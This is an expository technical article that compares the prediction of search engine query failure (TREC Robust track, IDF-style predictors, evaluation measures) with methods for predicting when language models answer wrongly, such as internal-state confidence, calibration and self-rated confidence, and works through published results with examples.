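# What predicting search engine failure teaches about predicting language model failure

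## Predicting failure without knowing the right answer

Query performance prediction (QPP) means estimating how good a search engine's results for a query are without human judgments of those results. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search, have worked on it since around 2000 and have found predictors that worked, failed, or worked in theory but not in practice. Language models pose nearly the same problem: given a question, and perhaps the model's answer, estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. Research on this problem includes uncertainty estimation, which derives such a score from the model's outputs or internal states, and work on self-knowledge, a model's ability to identify which questions it can answer correctly. Despite the similarity, it isn't obvious how much of the search research applies to language models.

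### How researchers test a search engine

*Predicting the Effectiveness of Queries and Retrieval Systems* (Hauff, 2010) uses a search for "jaguar" to show that whether a search fails depends on who is searching. When Claudia Hauff typed the word into Yahoo on 31 August 2009, seven of the first ten results were about cars and three were about the animal. The first page about the Apple operating system of that name was ranked 409th. The query is the words typed, while the information need is what the searcher wants to know. A fair test has to score the results against the information need.

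Researchers use a test collection for that. It consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of information needs with their queries, and relevance judgments, which are human labels for whether a document answers a need. The best-known collections come from TREC, a series of evaluations that the US standards institute NIST has run since 1992. TREC writes out each need as a "topic". The lecture slides *Test Collections* reproduce topic 351, whose title, "Falkland petroleum exploration", can serve as the query. The topic also has a longer text with the rule for judges, who count documents on exploration in the South Atlantic near the islands as relevant, but not those on exploration in continental South America.

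Average precision (AP) is a standard score for one ranked list, calculated from the relevance judgments. For each relevant document in the list, we find the fraction of documents up to and including that rank that are relevant. AP is the average of these fractions over all the relevant documents in the collection, counting zero for any that the engine doesn't return. For example, if there are three relevant documents and the engine puts them at ranks 1, 3 and 6, the fractions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and AP is 0.72. If it puts them at ranks 4, 5 and 6, AP is 0.38. The mean of AP over many queries, called MAP, is the usual score for a whole system.

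MAP averages over large differences between information needs. According to the textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009), a single system's scores commonly range from about 0.1 to 0.7 across needs, and scores usually vary less between systems on the same need than between needs for the same system. Much of the failure therefore depends on the question, which gives a predictor something to detect.

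The labels take a lot of work to produce and are imperfect. TREC's judges cannot read half a million articles for every topic, so they read only those that some competing system ranked near the top. Even so, the data sets that Hauff used each needed between 31,984 and 86,830 judgments, or 267 to 724 hours at thirty seconds per judgment. People also disagree about what is relevant. NIST has replied that test collections exist to compare systems, so disagreement matters only if it changes which system scores higher. QPP depends more heavily on the labels because it compares scores between queries, and NIST's reply does not obviously cover this use.

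### How researchers mark a language model's answer

For language models, the easiest case is a short factual question with one answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. One person wrote each question and its reference answer, a second person answered it independently, and the question was kept only if the two agreed. A separate language model compares the tested model's answer with the reference and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because including van Dijk contradicts the reference, and "I don't know" is not attempted.

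The OpenAI team read 300 automatically marked answers and disagreed with the marks on two, but automatic marking is less reliable elsewhere. Some studies count an answer as correct if it shares enough words with the reference, while others ask a model to judge. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found that these two kinds of marking disagree substantially. One simple method it tested scores an answer by its least probable word piece. This method ranked in the top three in an eighth of the comparisons, but choosing the marking rule to favour it could raise that to half.

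None of these labels exists when a real user asks something. Nobody has judged which documents are relevant to a query typed a second ago, and only the user knows the need behind it. A person asking a chatbot a question has no reference answer either. The labels are also missing when software writes the query. *Am I on the Right Track?* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that write their own search queries while answering a question. It uses query performance prediction (QPP) because no relevance judgments exist for those queries.

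### The correspondence, and where it is loose

The two problems line up piece by piece:

| Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Ranked list of documents | Several sampled answers to the same prompt |
| Retrieval scores | Token probabilities |
| Pre-retrieval prediction: uses only the query and statistics of the collection | Pre-generation prediction: made before the model has produced an answer |
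| Post-retrieval prediction: also uses the results | Post-generation prediction: also uses the answer or answers |
| Relevance judgments and average precision | Reference answer and a mark of right or wrong |

A search engine sorts documents by their retrieval scores. A language model produces tokens, which are words or word pieces, one at a time, each with a probability. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) groups common sources of a confidence score into three types: these token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and asking the model how sure it is.

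Most work on predicting language model failure scores an answer the model has already written. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) argued for making the estimate before the model generates its first token, which avoids spending computation on a long answer that may turn out useless. Search researchers have long made the same distinction between predicting before and after retrieval, and they generally find that prediction from the query alone takes less computation but is less accurate.

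Others have noticed the parallel. The image benchmark *PQPP* (2024) lets researchers compare predictors on prompts for an image generator with predictors on queries for an image search engine. Guo, Wu and colleagues made the link explicitly for text in *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (2026). They asked whether a reranker, a language model that reorders the results of a first search, can estimate how good its own ordering is.

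They also noted that the parallel is imperfect. A ranked list has graded quality, which depends on the order of many documents and on the metric, while a factual answer is often simply right or wrong. Disagreement between runs therefore means different things in the two cases. When a query had many relevant passages, the rerankers could put different good ones on top in each run, so the runs disagreed even though each was good. But if a model gives different answers to a question with one right answer, at least some of them must be wrong.

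A chatbot also needs more queries than a search engine to produce a set of results to compare. One search returns a list of many documents, but a chatbot returns only one answer each time it is asked. The agreement method that Ni and colleagues tested used ten answers per question.

The largest gap in the analogy is the document collection. A search engine works from a fixed set of documents, and a predictor can count how many of them contain each word of the query. A language model's training data can't fill this role, because outsiders cannot search it for most models and the model does not look anything up in it while answering. Half of what the search predictor uses before retrieval therefore has no direct counterpart, which makes the row for pre-retrieval prediction the weakest in the table.

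### Scoring the predictor

Researchers test a predictor on questions that have labels. They hide the labels from the predictor, then compare its predictions with them. For example, they might put five questions to a search engine and count a search as a success if its AP is 0.3 or more.

| Question | Predicted score | True AP | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | yes |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | no |
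| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | yes |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | yes |
| E | 0.2 | 0.05 | no |

QPP studies usually report a rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Kendall's tau compares the orderings one pair of questions at a time. Five questions make ten pairs. In eight of them, the question with the higher prediction also has the higher AP. In the other two, B–C and B–D, it has the lower AP. Tau is therefore (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's rho, which compares each question's position in the two orderings, is 0.7.

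Papers on language models mostly report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here A, C and D are successes and B and E are failures, which makes six pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher score in four of them, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. AUROC also measures order, but only between the two groups, so it no longer matters whether A should rank above C.

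Errors in the labels distort the measured AUROC. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that if a marker flips each label at random with probability p, the measured AUROC equals (1 − 2p) times the true AUROC, plus p. With one label in ten wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Random flips affect all methods equally, at least on large samples. Systematic errors are worse because they can favour one method over another.

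Halving every prediction, to 0.45, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1, doesn't change their order, so tau is still 0.6 and AUROC is still 0.67, even though question B's score has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4. Neither measure can therefore show whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success.

That is a matter of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies of being right. Wei and colleagues give the plain version: of all the answers for which a model states 75% confidence, 75% should be correct. B's failure proves nothing by itself, because an 80% chance fails one time in five. One needs many questions with scores near 0.8. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts the questions into groups by predicted score, takes the gap in each group between the average prediction and the success rate, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. With A, B and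 C in one group and D and E in the other, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.15, and the error is 0.12. After the halving it is 0.30. (Five questions are far too few for a real test.)

Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking either. Three of the five questions succeed, so predicting 0.6 for every question gives zero calibration error but does not distinguish between them.

A predictor can rank result lists better than another predictor but be less well calibrated, meaning that its predicted scores are further from the true ones. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the share of relevant passages in the top ten after a Llama model had reordered the passages. One had a language model judge every passage, and the other measured how well repeated orderings agreed. A predicted score of 0.8 therefore means that eight of the ten passages should be relevant, not that the search has an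 80% chance of success. Judging every passage ranked the lists better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.44 against 0.38, but its calibration error was about three times as large, at 0.50 against 0.17. Choosing by correlation alone would have selected the predictor with the less accurate scores.

Search researchers mostly judged predictions by correlation alone. Hauff distinguished three aims: identifying hard queries, ranking queries by difficulty, and producing scores between 0 and 1 that are comparable across collections. The standard measure for the third aim was the linear correlation coefficient, which stays the same if every prediction is halved.

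### What a prediction could be used for

The simplest use of a prediction is to warn the user that the results or the answer may be poor. A system could also ask for a rewording or offer extra terms, which would have helped the person looking for the Apple operating system. It could use more computation. For example, a search engine might run a slower and better ranking step, and a language model might reason for longer or fetch documents before answering. The system could also send the question to another document collection or a larger model, or decline to answer. Chen and colleagues list most of these uses for language models. Faggioli, Ferro and colleagues (2023), in *Report on the 1st Workshop on Query Performance Prediction*, list several for search, but warn that a high correlation need not lead to better results.

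How good the score must be depends on its use. If a company can run the slow method on only a tenth of its traffic, the score only has to rank queries well enough to identify the worst tenth. Deciding when to decline to answer usually requires accurate probabilities. For example, Wei and colleagues discuss a scheme in which a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and declining earns zero. Under this scheme, a system should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%, and it can apply that rule only if the answers it scores at 0.9 are right about 90% of the time.

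## Judging a question before the system answers it

The predictions that take the least computation use only the question, before the system has searched or generated anything. In 1997 NIST tested how well people could make such predictions as part of TREC-6, that year's round of its search evaluations. Nine staff members labelled each topic hard, middling or easy for a collection of news articles they already knew, without seeing any search results. *Tasks, Queries, and Rankers in Pre-Retrieval Performance Prediction* (Thomas, Scholer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the most accurate person's labels had a linear correlation of only 0.26 with the average precision (AP) the searches achieved, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in AP. The staff didn't agree with each other much either. The highest correlation between any two people's labels was 0.39.

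Hauff later ran a similar experiment with web searches. Thirty-three members of two research groups at the University of Twente rated 50 queries by the quality of results they expected. They gave high ratings to names such as "orange county convention center" and to concrete requests such as "wedding budget calculator", and low ratings to "map" and "the current". The average rating correlated at 0.46 with the real scores. Averaging over 33 people cancels out many individual errors, and the 0.26 correlation came from one person, so the higher figure doesn't show that Hauff's volunteers were better judges than the NIST staff.

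The volunteers seem to have expected specific queries to do well. The best-known pre-retrieval predictors are based on the same idea, but they measure how specific a query is by counting words.

### Predicting a search from word counts

Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare a word is in a collection of N documents, of which df contain the word:

IDF = log₁₀(N / df)

A word that occurs in every document scores 0, and the score goes up by 1 each time the number of documents falls tenfold. To score a whole query, one takes the average or the maximum over its words. Here is an example with invented counts for a collection of 500,000 documents:

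| Query | Documents containing each word | IDF of each word | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falkland petroleum exploration | 500; 5,000; 10,000 | 3.00; 2.00; 1.70 | 2.23 | 3.00 |
| current world problems | 100,000; 125,000; 100,000 | 0.70; 0.60; 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Both versions predict that the Falkland query will do better. Only one document in a thousand contains "Falkland", and many of those are probably about the islands, whereas a quarter of the collection contains "world". The two versions differ when a query mixes rare and common words. Adding "world" to the Falkland query lowers the average to 1.83 but leaves the maximum at 3.00.

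IDF has an obvious weakness. If a misspelled word occurs once in the whole collection, its IDF is 5.70, the highest possible score. SCQ, which measures the similarity between the query and the collection, avoids this. Zhao, Scholer and Tsegay (2008), in *Effective Pre-retrieval Query Performance Prediction Using Similarity and Variability Evidence*, introduced it along with a predictor called VAR. For each word,

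SCQ = (1 + ln cf) × ln(1 + N / df)

where cf is the number of times the word occurs in the collection, counting repeats. The right-hand factor is close to IDF, and the left-hand factor rewards words that the collection uses often. A word therefore scores highest if it occurs many times but in few documents. If "Falkland" occurs 2,000 times in its 500 documents, its SCQ is 59.4. If "problems" occurs 200,000 times in its 100,000 documents, its SCQ is 23.7. The misspelling gets only 13.1.

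VAR measures how much documents differ in their use of a word. Each document that contains the word gets a weight,

w = 1 + ln(tf) × ln(N / df)

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in that document. VAR is the standard deviation of these weights. If each of the 500 documents mentions "Falkland" exactly once, every weight is 1 and VAR is 0, so the word gives the search engine no reason to rank one of them above another. If half mention it once and half mention it ten times, the weights are 1 and 16.9, and VAR is 8.0. The engine can then separate articles about the islands from articles that mention them in passing.

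A search engine can calculate all these numbers when it builds its index, so the prediction takes almost no time. Some predictors don't need the index. One uses the average length of the query's words, on the theory that long words are specific, so it rates "Agoraphobia" above "Abuses of E-Mail". Hauff's counterexample is "BM25", the name of a ranking formula, which is short but would be very specific in a collection of news articles.

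*Predicting Query Performance* (Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft, 2002) tested average IDF on several sets of 50 or 100 TREC queries. Its Spearman correlation with AP ranged from 0.289 to 0.474. Average IDF is useful given how little computation it takes, but it puts many queries in the wrong order.

Their largest test, which used 1,804 queries that research groups had written for 50 topics, or about 36 wordings per topic, went worse. The correlation was 0.025 across all the queries, which is almost zero. Among different wordings of the same topic, it averaged 0.220 but varied widely between topics. Average IDF thus seemed especially bad at comparing queries about different topics, although Thomas and colleagues found in 2017 that several other pre-retrieval predictors track the task more than the wording.

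The correlation also depends on the search engine. Hauff plotted average IDF against AP for the same 50 queries on two engines. The linear correlation was 0.81 on a very basic engine, whose mean AP was 0.11, and 0.59 on a better one, whose mean AP was 0.23. Testing a predictor on a worse engine can therefore make it look better. On 50 web queries, the correlation for average IDF was only 0.22.

Word counts also don't capture meaning. In a collection full of sports news, "tennis" is a common word, so IDF predicts a poor search even though the word is unambiguous. Hauff also gives the example of "political field", where "field" is common and on its own could refer to farming or sport. "Political" makes the intended sense clear, but a predictor that scores each word separately doesn't account for this.

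### Predicting an answer from a language model's internal states

A language model has no index in which to count words, so researchers have looked for the same information inside the model. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained language models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The paper also studies P(True), for which the model first proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that it is true.

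P(IK) and P(True) are different quantities. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times and is right seven times. The ideal P(IK) is 0.7, while the ideal P(True) is 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. P(IK) can help decide whether a question is worth attempting, but even a perfect P(IK) can't show which three answers are wrong.

P(IK) and probes both need training on questions with known results. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Chen and colleagues cite two examples from 2024. Gottesman and Geva trained a probe to estimate how much a model knows about an entity, such as a person or place. Kossen and colleagues found signs that, before a model starts generating its answer, its internal states already contain information about how uncertain the model is over the answer's meaning.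 Someone has to collect the labelled questions for training, and a probe trained on one kind of question or one model may not work on another.

Chen and colleagues designed a method called Internal Confidence to avoid the training. It works as follows:

1. The prompt contains the question and asks the model to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer accurately.
2. The model processes this prompt once but generates nothing. At the last token and last layer, the method converts the internal state into a score for "Yes" and a score for "No", and turns the two into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "Yes" is called P(Yes).
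3. The method repeats the calculation at every layer and for the last several tokens of the prompt, which gives a grid of P(Yes) values.
4. It takes a weighted average of the grid. The weights fall off quickly with distance from the last layer and last token. In the published formula and settings, the last layer gets about 72% of the weight and the layer before it about 27%.

The team averaged across cells because the last layer isn't always the most accurate. When they tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on arithmetic word problems, the most accurate cell of the grid was at layer 27, several layers before the end. Finding the best cell for each model would require labelled questions, so they always centred the average on the last layer and token and included the neighbouring cells.

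They tested three models with between 3.8 and 14 billion parameters on trivia questions, science questions and the arithmetic problems. Each model answered every question once, always choosing its most probable next token, and the methods had to separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The table gives the average AUROC over the three sets of questions. Perplexity and predictive entropy come from research on answers, but here they measure how unpredictable the question's wording is to the model.

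| Method | Phi, 3.8 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | 0.598 | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| P(Yes) at the last layer and token | 0.598 | 0.555 | 0.609 |
| P(Yes), unweighted average of the grid | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.635 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.579 | 0.587 | 0.596 |
| Perplexity | 0.577 | 0.567 | 0.577 |

The best average, 0.671, is better than guessing but far from reliable. Internal Confidence did best on trivia with Qwen, at 0.719. On the arithmetic problems it had no clear advantage, since predictive entropy did about equally well for Llama and Qwen and much better for Phi (0.636 against 0.539).

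The scores are not dependable as probabilities either. Chen and colleagues write that Internal Confidence consistently has a lower calibration error, but their results are mixed. For Phi, Internal Confidence had an average error of 0.127, compared with 0.075 for P(Yes) at the last layer and token. For Llama, it had the lowest average error of the methods tested, at 0.151, and for Qwen it tied with the unweighted average at 0.168.

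The strongest argument for Internal Confidence is its speed. On the arithmetic problems with Qwen, it took 0.3 seconds per question, while eight methods that need a generated answer took between 9.8 and 181 seconds. All but one of those were also less accurate than Internal Confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.668. The exception, the probability of the whole answer, reached 0.685 but took 25 seconds. Chen and colleagues call their method the best in this comparison, but list among its limitations that it still lags behind methods that use the answer. Search researchers found the same trade-off between speed and accuracy.

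### What the two kinds of predictor can use

If a developer has published a model's training data, researchers could count the documents that mention the person or event in the question, much as a search predictor counts words in a collection. But even a thousand documents about a politician may not include the politician's date of birth.

The popularity of the subject could serve as a rough substitute. One could measure it by how many people read the encyclopedia article about the subject, for example, which requires no access to the model or its training data. But popularity gives the same score to an easy question and an obscure one about the same person, and to a weak model and a strong one. Internal states can reflect both the particular question and the particular model, but outsiders can't use them if a company offers the model only through an interface that returns text.

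A rare word helps a search engine because it singles out a few documents, but a rare name should be a bad sign for a language model answering from memory, which was probably trained on less text about it. The perplexity results on the trivia questions fit this, since treating predictable wording as a sign of success gave AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.62. Anyone who applies IDF to prompts therefore has to check whether high values predict success or failure, and can't assume that specific questions are easier.

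In a very rough comparison of accuracy, reading a model's internal states has not been much more informative than counting words in an index. *Reasoning About Query Difficulty to Predict Retrieval Effectiveness*, an anonymous draft from 2026, includes IDF among its baselines. On two small sets of real web queries, from TREC's Deep Learning tracks of 2019 and 2020, IDF had a Kendall's tau of 0.158 and 0.245. Ignoring ties, this means that it put about 58% and 62% of pairs of queries in the right order. The corresponding figures for Internal Confidence, its AUROCs, were 60% to 67%. Its task was somewhat easier, because every pair consisted of one success and one failure, while many of the search pairs had similar scores.

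### Having a language model explain why a query is hard

The main purpose of the 2026 draft was to make explicit why a query is difficult. Its anonymous team argued that language models are more useful for naming such reasons than for scoring queries directly. A language model first read a large set of training queries and suggested why each might be hard to search for. The team kept the 100 most common suggestions and had GPT-4o merge them into ten reasons, such as "too broad", "ambiguous" and "lacks necessary context". For each new query, a language model marks which of the ten apply. A smaller model, trained on queries with known results, then predicts the score from the query and these ten marks.

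The team called this method DRAQ and used it to predict how well BM25 would do. They also showed a language model five similar queries with their true scores, then asked it directly for the new query's score. The table gives Spearman correlations and the number of queries in each set.

| Predictor | MS MARCO (6,980) | TREC 2019 (43) | TREC 2020 (54) | DL-Hard (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDF | 0.154 | 0.245 | 0.353 | 0.125 |
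| SCQ | 0.014 | 0.162 | 0.132 | 0.179 |
| VAR | 0.083 | 0.152 | 0.077 | 0.035 |
| Asking a language model directly | 0.025 | −0.038 | 0.125 | 0.104 |
| DRAQ, with the Qwen3 8B model | 0.434 | 0.270 | 0.450 | 0.402 |

Asking the language model directly failed about as badly as asking the NIST staff had. IDF, which is only a logarithm of a count, predicted better than the language model on all four sets. DRAQ did better than both, and with nearly 7,000 queries, its lead on MS MARCO is too large to be chance. The results on the smaller sets are less convincing. The draft describes all of DRAQ's correlations as significant at the 1% level, but with 43 queries a correlation of 0.270 has a p-value of about 0.08.

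It is also unclear whether the reasons helped, because the comparison doesn't include DRAQ's smaller model trained without them. That model learned from MS MARCO training queries with known results, and it may have learned most of what it needed from the queries and their scores.

Three researchers checked the marks on 50 queries, and the language model agreed with their majority on 89% of the decisions. Most reasons don't apply to most queries, so the draft's other figures imply that answering "no" every time would have given about 84%. When the model marked a reason as present, the researchers agreed two times in three. Some of the draft's examples are also odd, such as "what is orthorexia" as a query that is too narrow.

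DRAQ takes 0.57 seconds per query, nearly all of it to run the language model. A BM25 search usually takes much less, so a system using BM25 could run the search and check the results before DRAQ had finished predicting them. DRAQ makes more sense for deciding whether to start something slower.

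## Asking systems to say which questions they will get wrong

In 2004 NIST had search engines predict their own failures in a shared test. The test was part of TREC's Robust track, which NIST had started a year earlier to make search engines more consistent. NIST wanted consistency because users see only the results of their own searches, so a good average doesn't help someone whose search finds nothing useful (Voorhees and Buckland, 2004, *The Thirteenth Text REtrieval Conference, TREC 2004*).

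A change to a search engine can improve its average score while making more searches fail. In *TREC2004 Robust Track Experiments using PIRCS*, Kwok, Grunfeld and colleagues (2004) tested query expansion, which adds words from the first results to the query. Over 249 topics, it raised mean average precision (MAP) from 0.251 to 0.298, but it also raised the number of topics with no relevant document in the first ten results from 29 to 39. Expansion helps when the first results are good, but otherwise it adds words from irrelevant documents. An engine that could identify its failed searches could avoid expanding those queries, and NIST wanted to find out how well engines could identify them.

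### Ordering 250 topics by difficulty

NIST's *TREC 2004 Robust Track Guidelines* (2004) required every entry to rank the 250 topics by predicted performance, from 1 for the best to 250 for the worst, with no ties. NIST released the topics on 3 June, set a deadline of 5 August and promised the new relevance judgments by 1 October. Fourteen groups submitted 110 runs, each a full set of results and predictions.

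However, only 50 of the 250 topics were new, so the groups made only a fifth of their predictions before the judgments existed. The other 200 topics came from earlier years and already had public judgments, which the groups could train on. NIST later dropped one new topic because it had no relevant documents, which left 249.

NIST scored the predictions with Kendall's tau. The best run reached 0.623, meaning it put about 81% of the pairs of topics in the right order. It was the only run the University of Illinois at Chicago sent, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2004), so it wasn't the luckiest of several attempts. The median was 0.277 for runs that used only a topic's short title and 0.318 for runs that used only its description, usually one sentence. Fourteen runs had a negative tau, so a random order would probably have done better.

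Tau gives a swap between two excellent topics the same weight as a swap between a good topic and a failure. Voorhees and Buckland therefore also report how much MAP improves when they drop the topics with the worst predictions. The five questions from the earlier example had AP scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05, listed from the highest prediction to the lowest. Dropping the last two leaves a MAP of 0.43, whereas dropping the two with the lowest AP leaves 0.53. The gap of 0.10 comes from predicting a good score for question B, which failed.

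NIST plotted both versions of MAP while dropping up to 50 topics and measured the area between the curves. Twenty-two runs had an area of 0.5 or less, which is an average gap of at most about 0.01 in MAP. Thirty had an area above 1.0. This measure also has a flaw. The smallest area belonged to a poor run with very low AP on almost every topic, because misjudging the order of topics adds almost nothing to the area when all the scores are close to zero.

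### How two groups made their predictions

Kwok's team at Queens College in New York used the fact that rare words help a search. For the top three terms in each query, the team recorded how many documents contained the term and how large a share of the query it made up. Most of the team's runs also used the query's length and the number of the first 200 results that contained all the query's words, all but one, or all but two. The team then predicted AP from these numbers using support vector regression, which fits a curve to known examples and ignores errors smaller than a set margin.

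IBM's laboratory in Haifa compared the results of a query with the results of its parts. Yom-Tov, Fine and colleagues (2004), in *Juru at TREC 2004*, describe the method, which they built around IBM's Juru search engine:

1. The engine runs the full query, then runs each of its keywords, and some pairs of related words, as separate queries.
2. For each part, the method counts how many of its top ten results are also in the top ten for the full query.
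3. It notes this overlap together with a rough measure of how common the part is in the collection.
4. A formula trained on earlier topics turns the pattern of overlaps into a predicted score.

One of IBM's example queries is about the impact of the Chunnel, the tunnel between England and France, on the British economy and the British way of life. Many irrelevant documents contain "British", "life" and "economy", and they crowd out the ones about the tunnel. IBM's method predicted the best performance for queries in which most of the words contributed to the results. For short titles, which have few parts to compare, IBM averaged 50 decision trees instead.

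The table gives Kendall's tau for some of the two groups' runs. With 49 topics, tau falls outside −0.19 to 0.19 by chance about one time in twenty.

| Run | All 249 topics | 49 new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Queens College, support vector regression, descriptions | 0.533 | 0.211 |
| Queens College, support vector regression, titles | 0.474 | 0.223 |
| Queens College, linear regression, descriptions | 0.318 | 0.330 |
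| Juru, descriptions | 0.387 | 0.429 |
| Juru, titles | 0.219 | 0.081 |

The run in the first row had the best result of any that used only descriptions, but its tau fell by more than half on the new topics. Kwok and colleagues attribute the high figures to the regression having been trained on 200 of the 249 topics. In the second row's run, which used titles, the lowest AP on the new topics was about 0.02, while the lowest prediction was 0.11. The method found two of the five worst topics. The team concluded that it wasn't accurate enough to choose a special treatment for individual queries.

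Juru's predictions for descriptions held up on the new topics. IBM had predicted each old topic with a formula trained on other topics, so its figures for the old topics were not inflated in the same way. But IBM found a bug after the deadline and recalculated all of Juru's figures, so they don't describe the predictions it had submitted. The overall 0.623 from Illinois may also be partly due to the 200 public topics.

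### The same topics in a new collection

In 2005, NIST removed the public judgments from the test by switching to a different document collection, AQUAINT. Its *TREC 2005 Robust Track Guidelines* (2005) had the groups search AQUAINT for 50 topics known to be difficult in the old collection. Nobody had yet judged any AQUAINT documents for those topics.

IBM trained one predictor for titles and one for descriptions on the old collection. *Juru at TREC 2005* (Yom-Tov, Carmel and colleagues, 2005) reports a tau of 0.262 for titles and 0.030 for descriptions on the new collection, AQUAINT. The new documents account for only part of these low scores, because the same 50 topics gave 0.362 and 0.053 on the old collection. The IBM team's explanation is that the predictors had learned from topics of all difficulties but now had to rank only hard ones. A predictor may separate easy topics from hard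 ones and still be unable to rank the hard ones.

Most of the hard topics were also easier in AQUAINT, so difficulty depends on the documents as well as the question. The track's organiser concluded in NIST's *Proceedings* (2005) that predictors trained on other collections do not generalise well. In the same volume, the Queens College team wrote that it didn't trust its predictions enough to use them to improve its searches.

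The area between the curves was now the official score for predictions, and the results again show its flaw. NIST's *Robust track results* lists a University of Massachusetts titles run with a MAP of 0.332 and an area of 2.63, and a descriptions run with a MAP of 0.200 and an area of 0.90. The descriptions run's area looks much better, but some of the difference may come from its lower MAP, which leaves less room for a gap between the curves.

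### An average that failures can pull down

The Robust track also needed a measure of search quality that reflected failures. NIST first tried the percentage of topics with no relevant document in the top ten, but this was unreliable. In Voorhees and Buckland's volume, the measure ranked pairs of runs in the wrong order 14.1% of the time when tested on 50 topics, while mean average precision (MAP) did so 2.4% of the time.

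The replacement was the geometric mean of AP. For n topics, one multiplies the AP scores together and takes the nth root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back. Here are two invented systems on three topics:

| System | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

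System X has the higher MAP, but its failure on topic 3 cuts its geometric mean to less than half of Y's. The same reversal happened in the 2004 results, where a run from the University of Glasgow did very well on more topics than one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but also very badly on more. Glasgow's run had the higher MAP (0.320 against 0.306) but the lower geometric mean (0.176 against 0.230).

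The geometric mean responds to relative changes in scores, so doubling a score from 0.02 to 0.04 raises it as much as doubling one from 0.4 to 0.8. MAP rises twenty times as much from the second change as from the first. On 50 topics, the geometric mean had an error rate of 5.2%, higher than MAP's but much lower than that of the percentage it replaced. NIST made the geometric mean the main measure for 2005.

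A single zero would make the whole product zero, so NIST adds 0.00001 to every score before taking logarithms. As a result, raising one topic's score from 0 to 0.0001 multiplies its adjusted score by 11. That counts as much as raising another topic's score from 0.05 to 0.55, although no user would notice the first change.

### Asking a language model how sure it is

One can ask a language model to answer a question and then state how confident it is, as a percentage or on a scale from 1 to 10. P(True), described earlier, instead uses a probability from the model's calculations. Stated confidence also works when a company's interface returns only text.

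A prompt that asks for a model's confidence can tell it to reason before it answers, to rate each step of its reasoning, or to give its four best guesses with a confidence for each. Researchers score the stated confidences by AUROC and calibration error, or by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A stated 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Researchers can split the Brier score into calibration error and resolution, which is higher when the ratings sort answers into groups with very different success rates.

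Models usually overstate their confidence. Wei and colleagues found this in 2024 when they asked models to state their confidence in their SimpleQA answers as a percentage. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues found the same in newer models in *Beyond Confidence* (May 2026).

NIST's rules for the Robust track required each system to rank the topics from 1 to 250, without ties. This forced the system to distinguish between topics, whereas a model that rates questions on a scale can rate them all easy. But a ranking can't show whether the system predicts failure on five topics or a hundred.

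### Seven ratings instead of one

Bhattacharyya's team suspected that confidence was the wrong thing to ask models about. Psychologists who study how people appraise situations consider several aspects, such as how much effort a situation takes and how pleasant it is. The team had twelve models answer questions and then rate each answer from 1 to 10 on seven scales: effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem, relevance to the model's goals, and confidence. The models always rated confidence last so that it couldn't influence the other ratings.

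The questions came from 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, mathematics, science and understanding people. Each domain had a standard set and a hard set, averaging about 400 questions each. The models included GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.0 Flash and several open models, the smallest with 3 billion parameters. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the results may not hold for the best ones today.

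Confidence was rarely the most informative rating. Effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better, with high effort treated as a sign of failure. On the standard questions, using each model's best rating instead of confidence raised AUROC by an average of 10.1 percentage points for the proprietary models and 8.4 for the open ones. On the hard questions, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points.

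These gains are somewhat inflated because the best of the seven ratings was chosen after the answers were marked. Confidence is one of the seven, so the best rating could never do worse than confidence. But the best rating was nearly always effort or ability, whereas chance would have spread the wins across all seven. Effort and ability also compared well with more elaborate ways of asking for confidence. On a smaller set of tasks, GPT's ability rating had an AUROC of 0.89, the same as its confidence when it had to give four guesses.

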